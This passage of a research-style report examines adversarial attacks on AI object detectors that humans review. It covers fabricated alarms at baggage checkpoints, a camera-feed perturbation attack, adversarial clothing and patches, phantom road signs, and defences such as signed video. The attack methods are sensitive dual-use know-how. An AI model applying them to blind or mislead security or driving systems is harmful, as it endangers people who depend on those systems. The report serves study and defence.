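That last detail probably explains much of the result. The controllers were already watching the traffic, so the alert was a backup to their own judgement, as in full review. Their alerts were also right about half the time, whereas *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. The five-facility study is good evidence that the "cry wolf" effect is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about a screener who sees only flagged bags,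 nearly all of them harmless.

### From false alarms to an attack

Researchers have published adversarial attacks on detectors for X-ray baggage images, so an attacker might be able to choose some of the detector's errors. A fabrication attack that makes the detector flag harmless bags would lower the share of alarms that are real. The experiments above suggest that reviewers would then accept fewer alarms and spend longer on the true ones, and that some would dismiss a flagged weapon. Experiments have measured the effects of false alarms, but the claim that an attacker could cause them deliberately is an inference.

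How much an attacker gains by fabricating alarms depends on how reliable the alarms were before the attack. At a checkpoint with 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, adding 5,000 fabricated alarms lowers the share of true ones from 1.8% to 0.9%. Screeners there already expect almost every alarm to be false, so the attack might mainly add to their workload. In a system with 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, adding only 720 fabricated alarms lowers the share from 50% to 10%. The attack can reduce trust more in this system because its reviewers have learned to take alarms seriously.

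A flood is also most useful to an attacker whose hiding attack is poor. In the earlier example of alarm review, with h = 0.8, a flood that made the reviewer dismiss three true alarms in ten instead of one would raise the attacker's chance of success only from 82% to 86%. With a weak attack, h = 0.2, the same change takes it from 28% to 44%. (The dismissal rates are invented. No experiment here gives a figure for how far a flood would move them.)

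This might not work smoothly, because fabricated alarms might look different from the usual false ones, and reviewers could learn to discount only the fabricated ones. Something like this may have happened in the 2025 experiment, where screeners whose wrong alarms were all miscues went along with fewer of them than screeners who saw a mixture. Anyone who tracks the daily alarm rate will also notice if a detector that normally flags 5% of bags starts to flag 10%, although a slow increase over several months would be harder to spot.

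Huegli and colleagues recommend that the first screener no longer be allowed to dismiss alarms. Every flagged bag would go to a second search, by hand or with equipment that detects traces of explosives, while the first screener still looks for weapons in the image. This would prevent a tired screener from dismissing a true alarm, but staff would also have to search a bag for every fabricated alarm.

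### Threat image projection

Airports have long used threat image projection (TIP) to counter the rare-target effect. TIP inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items into the images of passengers' real bags. The screener doesn't know which bags will get one. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical airport inserts these images into between 1% and 4% of bag images.

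When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without the projected item. If it wasn't, the bag goes for a further search. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that if a screener doesn't respond within a set time, the system displays a message about the miss. TIP therefore makes targets more common and gives regular feedback, which the only remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues combined.

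It also produces a score for each screener, the percentage of fictional threats found. The European Union requires extra training for anyone who falls below a threshold, so it matters whether the score means anything. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how consistent the scores were. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in ability, with the rest due to chance, such as one screener getting harder images. It rises with the number of projections according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

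r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability with a given number of projections, and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of 0.9, which is better suited to decisions about someone's job, requires nearly four times as many by this formula, and the researchers give 357. The average screener saw 345 in six months. By the last half-year, the number needed for 0.9 had risen to 728, which no screener reached, because average scores had climbed so high that they differed little between screeners. The data can't show whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures.

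The researchers then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore give some indication of how well a screener detects real threats, although screeners found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones.

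Part of the reason is that some projections look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test in which 83 screeners searched 600 TIP images from a large European airport, each shown either with or without its projected item. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Buser and colleagues cite a figure of one in three from the group's earlier study, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. The odd angles made items easier to find, but without those angles the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The contents of the bag mattered more, as the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers left out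 the simplest bags. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag.

There is less evidence that TIP improves the detection of real threats than that it measures something. The evidence for improvement comes mostly from Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets and from the newly trained screeners who did better after the target-rich set, but neither compares checkpoints with and without TIP. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests a similar idea in the laboratory, describes the rare-target effect as "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate". In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Double reading is a demanding comparison, and known cases could still help someone who works alone.

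### What the image library leaves out

TIP can only prepare screeners for what is in its library. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library held about 1,000 images, around 600 of them bombs, with each item shown from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A new disguise stays ultra-rare for screeners until someone adds it to the library. If people adjust to the frequency of each item separately, as the game players seemed to, seeing many ordinary bombs and pistols will do little to help them find an object that looks like none of these.

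A library of objects also contains no attacks on the detector. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' analysis had no automated explosives detection, so the scores measure how well people search unaided. They don't measure how the same people would do with a detector that gives no alarm or marks the wrong place. TIP could in principle be adapted to measure this. Projecting threats with no frame around them would measure c directly, and placing a frame elsewhere in the bag would test for the miscue effect. Both tests would work only under full review. Under alarm review, fictional threats would have to enter the alarm queue, so TIP could test only whether screeners dismiss true alarms.

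A good TIP score may be misleading if an attacker has altered the image before it reaches the screen, because a screener can find every fictional knife the system adds and still miss a real one that the attacker has erased. TIP can also create false reassurance without an attacker. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no projection.

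They therefore regard covert tests as a necessary complement. In a covert test, a real object in a real bag passes through the scanner, the detector and the alarm rule before it reaches a person, so the test can expose a failure at any of those stages, including a detector that never raises the alarm. But covert tests are far less frequent. The airport's screeners averaged about two and a half each over four years. Like TIP, covert tests cover only the objects and hiding places that the testers have thought of.

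## Altering the camera feed: the University of Exeter attack

An attacker who can reach the link between a camera and a computer can change the picture before the detector receives it. *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes such an attack, developed at the University of Exeter. It adds a faint pattern to every frame, which makes the detector report dozens of objects that are not there. The same method can instead make the detector miss real objects. The experiments tested only the detector, so how a reviewer would react can only be inferred from the published figures.

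### Who the "human in the middle" is

The current version of the paper calls this a "Human-in-the-Middle" attack. The human is the attacker, who sits between the camera and the detector. Wu and colleagues adapted the idea from network security, where a man-in-the-middle attacker secretly reads or changes messages between two computers. The name is confusing because "human in the loop" is the usual term for a system with a reviewer, and Wu and colleagues did not model or test a reviewer.

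An attacker on the link can alter images without first breaking into the computer's operating system. A printed pattern needs no break-in either, but Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vehicle misread altered traffic signs only when they were within half a metre of the camera and seen from certain angles. An attacker on the link changes the pixels directly, so the viewing angle doesn't matter. The attacker can also replace the pattern at any time. Wu and colleagues add that a manufacturer could build the pattern into the camera.

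### One pattern for every frame

A camera sends many frames a second, and calculating a separate change for each takes computing power. An attacker can avoid most of that work with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern the same size as the frame that is prepared in advance and added to every image. According to *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), such patterns work on images the attacker has never seen and are fairly easy to compute for a given network. *TOG* (2020) applied the idea to object detectors.

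To make the pattern, the attacker needs a copy of the model and some sample images, such as a short video of the scene. For each image, the attacker works out which small change to each pixel would increase a chosen objective, then adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction. Adjustments that help on only one image tend to cancel out, while those that help on most images add up. The attacker keeps the pattern faint by limiting how much any pixel can change.

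The objective used by Wu and colleagues combines the confidence c that a candidate box contains an object, the class probability p, and the box's width w and height h. Slightly simplified, it is

Σ(c·p) / Σ(w·h)²

where both sums run over all the candidates. Raising the objective fabricates boxes in two ways. It increases the scores of candidates that the detector would normally discard, so that more of them pass the threshold. It also shrinks the boxes, which helps them survive non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping duplicates. Two boxes 100 pixels wide and 10 pixels apart have an overlap of 82%, so one of them would normally go. If each is only 8 pixels wide, they don't overlap at all and both stay.

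Lowering the objective removes boxes by pushing the scores of real objects below the threshold. It also favours larger boxes, which overlap more and so are more likely to delete one another.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues attacked YOLO detectors using everyday photographs from the VOC2012 collection and video from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 30 seconds of driving on each of seven simulated maps, which differed in surroundings, time of day and weather. They calculated a universal pattern from the first map and tested it on all seven.

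Researchers usually measure such attacks by the fall in mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors. Wu and colleagues object that this score is about zero both when an attack fills the image with false boxes and when it removes every box. It also ignores how confident the detector is in a false box. They propose three metrics instead:

- **Mean confidence variation** is the average change in confidence over all candidate boxes, on the scale the model uses before it converts scores to values between 0 and 1.
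- **Number of boxes** is how many remain after non-maximum suppression.
- **Relative box variation** is the share of boxes that stay the same. If a frame has n₀ boxes before a change and n₁ after it, and m remain when non-maximum suppression runs on both sets together, the metric is (n₁ + n₀ − m) / n₁. Despite its name, a high value means that little has changed.

The table gives the results of the fabrication attack after 100 rounds of calculation, alongside the universal version of TOG.

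| Metric | Exeter, training map | Exeter, six other maps | TOG, training map | TOG, six other maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence variation | 7.10 | 3.82 to 6.18 | 2.66 | 0.75 to 2.47 |
| Average number of boxes | 346 | 25 to 100 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| Relative box variation | 0.08% | 0.3% to 11.2% | 43% | 65% to 97% |

A confidence variation of 7.10 is very large. It would take a candidate from a confidence of 0.1% to about 55%.

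Much of the gap in the table between TOG and Wu and colleagues' attack probably comes from how the patterns were adjusted rather than from the two objectives. Wu and colleagues made the adjustments to their own pattern smaller after each round, which kept it from jumping around, but ran the original TOG without this improvement. In their tests on single images, both objectives did well when the adjustments shrank quickly, and they declined to call either superior. All seven maps also come from one simulator, so the results don't show that the pattern would work on a real street.

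The paper gives no figures for the hiding version, although that is the more dangerous one under alarm review.

The attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker needs the model's structure and parameters, and it also requires control of the camera or its link. The paper's conclusion states that the attack makes no assumption about access to the detection system, but this is true only of the computer's operating system. Getting a copy of the model may be easy if the system uses a public one. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) examined 1,696 object-detection projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven popular models, often with the same downloaded parameters. A detector that a company trains itself and keeps private is harder to attack.

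### Attacks on duplicate removal

Daedalus is an earlier attack that also shrinks boxes so that duplicates survive. A YOLO detector produced 812 boxes on 100 ordinary photographs and 286,469 on the altered versions, or nearly 2,900 per image. Wang and colleagues also printed the pattern on posters, which worked indoors at up to 1.8 metres. Discarding unusually small boxes did little to stop the attack.

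Later attacks were meant to slow the detector down. Non-maximum suppression compares candidate boxes with one another, so it takes longer when there are more of them. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a universal pattern that adds "phantom" candidates while preserving most of the real detections, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. The pattern increased processing time by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test, the rate fell from about 40 frames per second to 16. A more aggressive pattern produced 19,200 candidates, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. *Overload* (2023) reduced the computation needed to make such attacks and reported processing times up to ten times as long.

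These attacks look much weaker in realistic conditions. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested four of them, including Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, and found that the rest of the system could tolerate the delays. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. The universal patterns failed when the images came from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes.

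Gu and colleagues also caution that the tests covered only one family of detectors, and that the conclusion about delay came from timing non-maximum suppression on artificial sets of boxes and working out whether an attack could produce enough of them. Results from Monteuuis and colleagues, who did not test the Exeter attack, give reason to doubt that a pattern from one simulated map would work on a different camera's video.

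Some recent detectors do not use non-maximum suppression, but attacks can still slow a later stage of the system. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, *TrackFlood* (2026) fills the output of such detectors with false objects, which overloads the tracker, the program that follows each object from frame to frame. A faint universal pattern made the whole process take at most 1.47 times as long and caused no missed deadlines. A pattern four times as strong made it take up to 13.5 times as long.

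A guard is unlikely to notice an alarm arriving a few hundredths of a second late. The number of boxes matters more to a reviewer, and common YOLO software limits it to 300 per image by default. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, the attacked images showed 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. But a limit that low could let fabricated boxes hide a real intruder. If the software keeps the boxes with the highest scores, ten fabricated boxes scored 0.95 would displace a real intruder's box scored 0.91.

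### What a reviewer would see

Suppose someone adds the Exeter pattern to the fence camera's feed in the earlier example, and the guard's screen shows the same altered frames. Wu and colleagues limited the change to 8, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, so the guard would see a normal field, perhaps slightly grainy, covered with dozens of small boxes with nothing in them.

The guard would almost certainly conclude that the detector was broken. In the earlier formula for fabrication, f × a, f (the detector's part) is close to 1 but a (the reviewer's part) is close to 0. An attacker who wants the police to respond to an imaginary gunman would do better to fabricate one plausible box.

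An attacker could still use the flood for sabotage. At ten frames per second and 60 boxes per frame, the detector would report 600 boxes a second, and the guard would have to silence it and watch the video unaided. But the guard would know something was wrong and could send someone to check the camera.

The hiding version gives no such warning, so under alarm review the guard's screen looks the same as on a quiet night. The intruder is still visible under full review, because the faint pattern doesn't remove anything a person can see.

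Jang (2025) warns in *Signing Right Away* that an attacker who controls the link can replace the camera's picture with a completely fabricated video, which the computer will accept as real. Old footage of the empty fence would fool the guard as well as the detector, but it could expose the attacker if it shows a dry path while it is raining or leaves out a colleague on patrol. Replacing the video therefore makes most sense against full review. Under alarm review, the faint pattern is enough, and the live picture will still look normal to anyone who glances at it.

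### Why counting boxes is not enough

The three metrics were designed to study how the pattern develops during the calculation, and they are useful for that. They are a poor guide to how an attack would affect a system whose outputs people review.

If a frame has ten correct boxes, one of them around an intruder, a hiding attack that removes only the intruder's box gets the intruder past the guard under alarm review. The number of boxes falls from ten to nine, so relative box variation is (9 + 10 − 10) / 9, or 100%, the same as for an attack that did nothing. Mean confidence variation hardly changes either. If the detector produces 8,400 candidates and the attack lowers the confidence of a dozen of them from 0.91 to 0.5, the average changes by about 0.003, compared with 7.10 for the Exeter pattern.

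Adding one convincing false "person" in the bushes to the same frame also scores badly. Relative box variation is then 91%, and a successful attack is supposed to bring it close to 0%. Yet a guard may well believe that one box and send someone out, but would only call a technician on seeing 346 boxes.

A better measure would be the share of final decisions that the attack changes. Measuring this would require reviewers using the system's real screen and alarm rule, some with clean video and some with attacked video. For a hiding attack under alarm review, the researchers could leave out the reviewers and count how often the intruder's box stays below the threshold in every frame, since one frame with an alarm may be enough to alert the guard.

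### Protecting the link

The most direct defence is to make changes on the link detectable. Jang notes that the standard link between an image sensor and its processor carries pixels without encryption or authentication. A message authentication code adds the authentication. The camera and the processor share a secret key, which the camera uses to calculate a short tag from each frame. The processor repeats the calculation on the frame it receives. If even one pixel has changed, the tags don't match, and an attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for the altered frame. Numbering the frames also prevents the attacker from replaying old ones.

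A message authentication code works however faint the pattern is. The defence proposed in the 2017 paper on universal perturbations uses a network that cleans each image before the main model receives it, and a second component that detects the pattern. Both have to recognise an attack from its effect on the image, which an authentication code doesn't need to do.

MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the standard link, has published specifications for this protection. Its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* is aimed first at wired cameras in cars and lets designers protect all, part or none of each frame. The group's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a December 2025 addition that protects the commands sent to the camera. However, the framework is for MIPI's own type of link, and the Exeter attack used a USB camera.

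ONVIF, which sets standards for networked security cameras, is working on signed video and expects to release the final specification at the end of 2026. Its *Media Signing Add-on* page explains that the camera signs the video when it creates it, so that software can later check each frame. The draft specification, *Media Signing*, covers only changes made after the video leaves the device. ONVIF presents the system mainly as a way to help investigators, insurers and courts tell whether a recording is genuine. A guard needs to know while the intruder is still at the fence, so the system would have to check each frame before the detector uses it.

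Authentication doesn't help if the camera itself alters the frames, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a dishonest manufacturer, because the camera will sign the altered frames. It also doesn't help against a pattern on a real object in the scene. A failed authentication check should raise its own alarm. If the system silently discards the frame instead, an attacker can keep frames from reaching the detector by corrupting the data, without needing a copy of the model.

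### A second camera and a true picture

A second camera with its own link and detector makes a hiding attack harder, because the attacker has to get past both. Suppose the attack beats the first detector with probability 0.8, and the second, which nobody has attacked, misses an intruder 10% of the time. If an alarm from either is enough and their errors are independent, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. The guard also gets more false alarms, because they now come from both cameras. The benefit shrinks if both links run through the same unlocked cabinet.

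The reviewer should also be able to see the image without boxes, which makes it easy to check whether a fabrication attack has produced boxes with nothing inside them. But removing the boxes from an altered frame doesn't restore the original picture. If the attacker may have erased or replaced something, the reviewer needs video that reaches the screen by a route the attacker doesn't control.

Under alarm review, an accurate picture doesn't help if no alarm prompts the guard to open it. The system could also send the guard some unflagged frames at random. If an intruder is in view for 20 seconds and the guard gets one frame per camera at a random moment each minute, that frame has a one in three chance of showing the intruder. If the guard then has a 70% chance of noticing the intruder, the hiding attack's chance of success falls from 80% to about 61%. With forty cameras, however, the guard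 would have to check forty extra frames a minute, nearly all of them empty, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

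## Physical patches, disguises and projections that people overlook

An attacker who can't reach the camera's cable can put a printed, worn or projected pattern in front of the camera instead. This takes no break-in, but passers-by, guards and drivers can see the pattern, so it has to fool the detector and also look to people like a normal part of the scene. Researchers have shown many times that such patterns can fool detectors, but they have tested far less often whether people overlook them.

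### Who has to overlook it

How ordinary the pattern has to look depends on who will see it. Suppose an intruder at a fence wears a jumper that hides people from the detector. Under alarm review, the guard never sees the image, so a garish jumper works as well as a plain one unless somebody walks past. Under full review, the guard sees a person at the fence in the middle of the night, which looks suspicious whatever the person is wearing. Ordinary-looking clothes help most in places like railway stations, where the guard expects to see people and has no reason to look closely at any one of them.

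Making a pattern look ordinary usually makes it less effective against the detector, because it rules out many of the patterns that work best. Suppose a garish patch fools the detector 90% of the time, but someone notices it and steps in 60% of the time. A discreet patch fools the detector 50% of the time, and someone notices it and steps in 10% of the time. If fooling the detector and escaping notice are independent, the garish patch succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the discreet one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With nobody watching, the garish patch would succeed more often, at 90% compared with 50%.

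### From printed squares to camouflage clothing

In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a patch that stopped the YOLOv2 detector from recognising the person it was attached to. Most earlier attacks on detectors outside the laboratory had targeted stop signs, according to *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020). Stop signs are flat and all look alike, whereas people differ in size and pose. Thys and colleagues did not test how the viewing angle affected their patch.

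Hoory and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and changed the patches on them according to the camera's position, so that the attack would work from more angles. YOLOv2 failed to report a car in up to 90% of video frames across a wide range of angles. They switched the patches by hand because they had not built a device to track the camera. Since labelling a car as a truck does little to disguise it, they also designed patches to make the detector label the car as an unrelated object, which worked up to 72% of the time. However, people on the street would notice a car with glowing screens on its sides.

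Designers of adversarial clothing have moved towards less conspicuous patterns. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces the change from T-shirts with a single printed patch, to fabrics with a repeated pattern that works from every side, to AdvCaT, which looks like ordinary camouflage. In tests reported in *AdvTiles* (2026), people wore a newer camouflage, AdvCaT and normal camouflage indoors and outdoors. The new pattern evaded the detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle and normal camouflage had almost no effect. But camouflage can also influence a reviewer, and the boy in Florida whose clarinet was mistaken for a rifle was wearing it.

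Some designs are meant to hide the object from people as well. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) first makes an object blend into its background to human eyes, then alters part of the surface to defeat the detector. The paper calls the result a "good trade-off" between the two aims.

Research on road signs provides some figures for this trade-off. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to make fabrication attacks, patterns that drivers take for an advert or graffiti but that a car's software reads as a traffic sign. They report that NDD, an earlier method that uses an image generator, made natural-looking pictures but fooled the software only 15.3% of the time. Their own method, DiffSign, averaged 83.3% in physical tests and 97% on the systems of two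 commercial car brands. Comparing 15.3% with 83.3% probably overstates the improvement, because they put DiffSign's overall advantage over NDD at about 3.6 times.

NDD's pictures often still contained the word "STOP" or a speed, and 68% of participants in a user study took them for normal traffic signs. Ma and colleagues consider this a weakness of NDD. It may not be a failure for an attacker, since a driver who also reads "STOP" is more likely to accept the car's braking. But such a picture is little more than a fake road sign, which the authorities will recognise and take down.

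The trade-off also depends on how much of the object the attacker can change. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) digitally repainted whole vehicles to match their surroundings. On aerial photographs, this cut one detector's average precision, an accuracy score, from 98.3% to 22.9%. A natural-looking patch that covered much less of the vehicle cut it only to 89.2%. The repainting also fooled multimodal language models, which might be used as cheap reviewers. Their accuracy in detecting whether an aerial image contained a vehicle fell from 96.3% to about 11%.

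### Measuring what people notice

Most claims that physical attacks looked natural had little evidence to support them as of 2023. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, 20 of which emphasised that the attack looked natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 had no experiment to support this, and only five had tested it on people.

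Li and colleagues made 2,688 images of cars in a driving simulator, varying the distance, angle and lighting. Some cars were plain, some had harmless painted designs, and the rest carried one of five published attacks. Each of 126 participants looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They rated how natural each image looked on a five-point scale. Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77.

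Changing the viewing conditions alone raised naturalness ratings by up to 35%, with attacks looking more natural from further away and in brighter light. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from certain angles, so a researcher who tests from a single angle can easily rank them wrongly. Participants also gave lower ratings when their gaze concentrated on the car.

These ratings are a useful check on researchers' claims, but they don't show how many people would notice an attack. The participants were looking for anything unnatural, while a busy driver may miss a pattern that a rater would mark down. A low rating also doesn't mean people would be suspicious, because they see ugly cars every day and don't report them. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, which could save researchers the cost of recruiting people. The correlation between the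 model's ranking and people's was 0.75 on simulated images but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

More recent studies have asked people different questions, so their results are hard to compare. Fang and colleagues asked which of three methods best matched a vehicle to a reference area. Participants chose the team's own method 53.1% of the time when the reference was the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and 85.3% when it was something typical of the scene. But in one example, the method makes cars in a car park look like trees, so a car can match its reference well and still stand out from the cars around it.

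*IAP* (2025) reports a more direct test of a patch designed to be invisible. In the test, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They could pick the altered image or say that both looked clean or both altered. They picked correctly 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another method's patches. Random guessing among the four answers would give 25%, so most of them presumably thought that both images were clean. This is strong evidence that people can't see the patch on a screen, even when they know that some images contain one.

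The study closest to ordinary viewing conditions concerns lane detectors, which find road markings, rather than object detectors. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack in which sunlight passes through openings in a roadside canopy and makes bright stripes that the software detects as lane lines. In a road test, a car with a driver-assistance device left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate study under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the stripes. But a driver on a real road would also feel the car drift, a much stronger warning than the stripes.

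Other researchers simulate the driver. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), the simulated driver intervenes according to fixed rules and thresholds. The paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently in an emergency. Such a simulation can test whether a driver who reacts after a given time could prevent a crash, but it can't measure how many drivers would react in time.

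### Hiding the purpose of the attack

An attacker may not mind people seeing the pattern if nobody can tell what it is for. Li and Shafto, in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024), imagine a man who sticks a patch on a bench. The patch makes a self-driving car miss a nearby stop sign, and the car hits a pedestrian. The man says the patch is art, and the police struggle to prove otherwise because it was on the bench rather than the sign.

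This can work because detectors use an object's surroundings to help recognise it, so changing one object can alter another's score. Li and Shafto tested five detectors on everyday photographs. In each photograph, they chose two objects that didn't overlap, altered the pixels of one and checked whether the detector still found the other. They tried to make the detector miss the second object, give it a particular wrong label, or make any error at all.

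With randomly chosen pairs, every attack succeeded some of the time on every detector. Attacks succeeded much more often when the altered object was large and close to the target, and when the detector was already unsure of the target. When all three conditions were met, vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD, another fast detector. These attacks succeeded less often on the other three detectors, but attacks that aimed for any error still succeeded over 60% of the time.

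These conditions favor the attacker. An object counted as "large" if it filled more than a quarter of the image, and the detector counted as "unsure" if its confidence score was below 0.5. The experiment counted any detection above 0.3. A system with an alarm threshold of 0.5, like the one at the fence, would have ignored those targets even without an attack.

Li and Shafto altered digital images and had full access to the models. An attacker could only explain the change innocently, for example as decorating a bench, if it were made to the physical scene rather than to pixels in a camera feed. For a physical version, Li and Shafto cite other researchers' work on patches placed away from the target. They also didn't show the altered scenes to investigators, so it is only a hypothesis that people would fail to infer the purpose of the changes.

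The law is a problem, since a prosecutor has to prove malicious intent and US computer-crime law does not explicitly cover adversarial examples. But a copy of the detector on the suspect's laptop would be strong evidence of intent. The disguise is unlikely to fool a reviewer at the time of the attack, because the stop sign is still in plain view. It might delay a later investigation if the analysts examine only the sign and find nothing wrong with it.

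### Phantoms that last half a second

A projected image can disappear before anyone examines it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call such images "phantoms" in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a paper on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Tesla Model X braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour. They also briefly inserted a stop sign into an advert on a roadside screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a device that only warns the driver, gave false notifications.

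Accounts differ on how long the phantom has to last. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* relays a report that 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device. The researchers' project page says that a sign lasting an eighth of a second stopped the Tesla. Both could be true if the shorter sign worked only some of the time. The tests used 2020 technology, so the timings may not apply to current cars.

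A stop sign shown for half a second is visible to anyone looking straight at the screen, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that places the sign in the parts of an advert least likely to attract the eye. A driver watching the road would probably miss it, but the experiments measured how the cars reacted, not what drivers noticed. The assumption still needs to be tested on people who don't know the sign is coming.

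Whether the driver notices may not matter much. The earlier formula for fabrication, f × a, applies only when a reviewer has to accept the false object before anything happens. That is true of the Mobileye device, because the driver decides how to respond to its warning. The Tesla braked by itself, so its driver could only correct the mistake afterwards, when a car behind might already have hit it. The short duration matters more for the attacker's chances of getting away, because a phantom leaves nothing at the scene for investigators.

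*bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes hiding a phantom sign in a printed advert by tampering with the file before it goes to the printer. The attacker never has to visit the road, but the evidence stays on the billboard. *Ghost Attack* (2026) takes the idea of passing off a flat image as a solid object and applies it to face recognition.

### A faint pattern over military video

Watching several camera feeds for targets is exhausting, and distant or camouflaged vehicles can be barely visible, so detectors are meant to relieve human observers. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO tested whether a pattern could hide vehicles from such a detector without the operator noticing it. They laid the pattern digitally over the whole frame, so their method is closer to the Exeter attack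 than to a physical patch. Unlike the Exeter paper, theirs reports figures for hiding objects from the detector.

The video showed nine military and civilian vehicles, in visible light and infrared, at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres. The table gives the daytime infrared results as van Lier and colleagues raised the limit on how much the pattern could change each pixel.

| Largest change (out of 255) | Detector's mean average precision | Vehicles found |
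|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 11 | 0.00 | 2% |

A pattern with a limit of 4 hid almost nothing, and one with a limit of 8 hid nearly everything. The researchers chose 8 because the pattern became more visible from 9 upwards. But they judged visibility by looking at the images themselves, without operators, and they accept that trained operators might notice the pattern.

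A pattern made from vehicles at 1.5 kilometres reduced accuracy at the other distances by 89% on average. The median reduction is over 95% according to the abstract, but 90% when calculated from the paper's figures for each distance. Another pattern, made from two of the vehicles, reduced accuracy on the other seven by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in nighttime infrared and 75% in visible light. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

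Full review would help less here than at the fence. An operator looking for a vehicle several kilometres away may well miss it even without automation bias, so c is already low. Even with no attack, the detector's score at 4.5 kilometres was only 0.10. The operator's best clue might be the lack of boxes. The pattern hides every vehicle, and van Lier and colleagues point out that a detector that normally marks ordinary traffic would look suspicious if it suddenly marked nothing.

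### Asking for more evidence

Most defences against these attacks require evidence beyond a single camera frame. A rule that makes the system slower to accept a detection protects against fabricated objects but makes real ones easier to hide.

The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had no solid object to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked on the camera's detection alone. A car that braked only when the radar also detected something would ignore the phantom, but it would also ignore a real pedestrian that the radar missed. With that rule, an attacker could also hide an object by fooling just one of the sensors. To guard against hiding, an alarm from either sensor should be enough, as with the two cameras at the fence.

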